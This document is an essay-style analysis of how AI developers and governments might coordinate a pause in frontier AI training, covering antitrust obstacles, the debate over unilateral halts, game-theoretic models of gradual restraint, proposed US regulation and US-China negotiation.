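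The companies do have an antitrust problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that this case may bar enforcement agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

Most of the Chamber's experts still opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The opponents thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from collusion, and many wanted the agencies to state in advance what they would allow, for example in letters reviewing specific plans. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

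An agreement to stop training better models is harder to defend under current law than joint safety work, because it limits competition directly, while a common testing standard may do so only as a side effect. The forms of cooperation that are easiest to defend are therefore the ones that do least to slow a race.

Antitrust law discourages simultaneous pledges. Any company may stop by itself, but it could be taken to court for agreeing on a date with its rivals, so each developer waits for another to halt first.

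Officials have so far told the companies to act on their own. That September David Sacks, who built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said that safety was the companies' responsibility (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*). The companies were waiting for legal protection, but the government expected them to act first.

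### A first halt with an expiry date

A company that halts alone avoids the antitrust problem. In the autumn of 2026, *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, started a long argument about whether companies should do this. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies worried about AI should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign.

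Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's case against stopping alone. Alexander would prefer a global pause but expects that plan to fail, so he wants to protect the chances of a good outcome without one. He thinks those chances depend on careful companies being near the front, and a company that stopped alone would give up that position. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, similarly argues that precautions are expensive and that a company can take them only with a lead. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everybody would take more risks.

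In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one that the most careful companies arrange among themselves. He rejects pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks people who hear every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal for a one-sided one.

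Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's stronger version, a leading developer stops its largest training runs and perhaps smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them. If others do not follow, the developer resumes training. It would keep its revenue and safety researchers, which partly answers Anthropic's argument that a developer that stops alone can no longer do useful safety work.

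Whether this is worth doing depends on how far it changes the chance of a joint halt. If the pause costs the developer 6 and a mutual halt would be worth 30 to it, the pause pays when

increase in the chance of a mutual halt × 30 > 6.

The pause therefore has to raise that chance by more than a fifth, for example from 10 per cent to over 30. Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

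| Assumption | Net cost of the pause | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three months at a cost of 2 a month | 6 | 20 points |
| One month at a cost of 2 | 2 | 7 points |
| Three months, plus a 5% chance that the lost lead brings a disaster worth −100 | 11 | 37 points |
| Three months, but the pause itself spares the developer 4 in expected harm | 2 | 7 points |

An expiry date limits how much the side that pauses first can lose, but it must leave rivals enough time to respond. If they need two months to confirm the halt and another to decide whether to match it, a one-month pause will end before any of them can join.

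The third row is the outcome Alexander worries about. The fourth depends on whether a careful company's own models are dangerous, as does much of the disagreement over analogies. Alexander compares a company that stops alone to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace compares a company that carries on to a country that builds an arsenal capable of ending humanity because another country is building one. The careful side's restraint removes no danger in Alexander's analogy but a good deal in Pace's. Gan's model falls in between: one careful lab's restraint removed some of the danger, but much less than a common rule would.

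Nobody has measured how much a pause by one developer would raise the chance of a joint pause. The nuclear record includes one clear failure, the Soviet halt of 1985, and one halt that the United States did follow, though circumstances had by then changed for other reasons. Two cases are too few to show how hard a threshold of one fifth would be to meet.

An expiry date also doesn't remove the gain from halting second. Rivals gain ground for as long as the first developer is halted, so their best move is to halt on the last day. An expiry date still improves on an open-ended offer, because a rival that wants a joint halt loses it by waiting too long, but a rival that would rather keep developing alone will let the offer lapse. The threat to resume also has to be real. Gorbachev extended his halt on nuclear tests while American tests continued, so Washington lost nothing by ignoring a deadline.

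Irving also disputes that a conditional pledge is easier to ask of a company. To carry one out, executives must act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' future behavior, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's clauses on competitors support this, since they require a delay only when the evidence is "clear" or "strong". Irving's own proposal has some of the same difficulty, because the company still has to judge whether anyone has followed it. But it makes that judgment after it has halted, while a company in doubt under a conditional pledge never halts.

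Mowshowitz concedes that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees with Alexander about the consequences of stopping. He thinks extreme versions might hurt Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help both plans on balance, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticizes Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. As he describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as racing to win, and that people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are the good ones.

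The theory of preemption supports part of this objection. Under Plan C, a larger lead allows a longer pause, so each extra month of lead is worth more than it would be without a planned pause. A company that doubts the others consider it careful has even more reason to hurry. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause when the time comes, in which case the plan would result in a race with no pause.

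### Halting in small steps

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggests another way to make going first less risky. Two people might each promise a large gift to charity on condition that the other gives too. Neither wants to pay first, but if they divide the gifts into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith with a small sum and stop if the other doesn't pay.

A developer that would lose 12 units by halting unmatched could split the halt into twelve steps that each risk 1 unit. But if developers A and B take turns and each step takes a month to confirm, a full halt would take two years, compared with two months if each halted in one step.

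*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project that is worth nothing until it is finished. Neither can recover what it has paid or commit to paying more. They pay in instalments, and some projects that would have benefited both never get finished. The partners do better when nobody has to pay until the promises cover the whole cost, which is an argument for pledges that take effect only once enough parties have signed.

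Even a partial slowdown is useful, because every delay reduces the danger a little. *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, by Lockwood and Thomas (2002), fits this case. In its model, two players can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In the best equilibrium, cooperation rises gradually, and under fairly general conditions it never reaches the level that would be best for both.

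In a simple example, two developers, A and B, take each step of restraint at the same time, and if one skips a step, the other takes no more. Each unit of restraint lowers the payoff of the developer that adopts it by 1 a month and raises its rival's by 2. If A skips a step, it gains 1 a month on every unit in that step but loses a net gain of 1 a month on every unit still to come. Leaving aside losses from delay, A will therefore keep going only if the current step is no larger than all the later ones put together. There can be no final step, because A would lose nothing by skipping it. The fastest schedule that gives neither developer a reason to skip covers half the remaining restraint at each step. If each unit raises the rival's payoff by only 1.5 a month, each step can cover at most a third of what remains.

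| Steps taken | Share of a full halt, if restraint is worth 2 to the rival | If it is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% |
| 3 | 88% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% |

AI developers could move faster than this, because they can undo most kinds of restraint. If its rival doesn't do its part, a developer could withdraw its earlier steps as well as refuse to take new ones, which gives the rival more to lose. However, a developer can't undo revealing its secrets to inspectors.

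Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its own research is a small step of this kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates that keeping to it throughout a rapid takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay to one training run is longer but would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the second figure is slightly too low.

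Small steps give developers little reason to rush beforehand, and a rival could match them without giving up much. But if AI is advancing quickly, dangerous models may arrive before the steps have restrained development much.

### Laws that bind every domestic developer

A law can stop all of a country's developers on the same day, whatever they think of each other. It can also change the payoffs by penalizing violations. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer gains 1 by running regardless of what its rival does, so halting becomes the better choice if the expected penalty is above 1. The penalty itself has to exceed 2 if regulators catch half of all violations, and 5 if they catch a fifth.

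The outline Amodei published in November 2026 has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

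The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that a limit that started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would cause less delay, because a developer could divide a large advance into several small ones.

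Passing a law takes time, so developers would see it coming and might hurry to act first, as North Carolina's landowners did before the wetland rules. A waiting period should cause less of a rush than a full halt, because it applies to each new model separately and does not fix developers' relative positions for years.

Politics is the larger obstacle. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want strict rules but notes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who favours light ones. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

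Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was writing the rules to suit itself. In October he had made a more specific complaint about an earlier bill drafted by Anthropic. The bill classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

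The charge of self-interest deserves a serious answer, because a halt preserves the leader's advantage and Anthropic is close to the front. A higher threshold would address the complaint about start-ups. The effect on the leaders depends on how the law slows them. A rule that delays every company equally keeps the leader ahead. A cap on model capability lets the followers catch up, so a leading company that supported one would be hard to accuse of protecting its lead.

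### What domestic law leaves to governments

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so it would reduce a contest among many companies to one between two governments, each of which could still gain by halting second. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Even if this is right, both governments could accept it and still wait for the other to begin.

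Lifland proposes that the United States pause first. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic law can't be enough. Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, opposes any American pause that China does not join.

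Under this plan, the United States would halt first, with no fixed expiry date. China could gain by prolonging the talks while American developers were paused, so Washington would have to judge when negotiation had turned into delay and the halt should end. A fixed date would remove that incentive, but it might also end the pause just as the talks were making progress.

Congress avoided both problems in the nuclear testing law of 1992, which set an end date for American tests but allowed them to resume if another country tested. A similar AI law could halt American developers on a set date and release them if China's AI passed a stated level of capability. China would not have to prove anything before the halt began. But a secret training run may be hard to detect, unlike most foreign nuclear tests. The law would also need a Congress and a president willing to have American companies stop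 first.

The White House and China have taken one much smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. Using the hotline requires neither side to give anything up, and it does not slow anyone's AI development.
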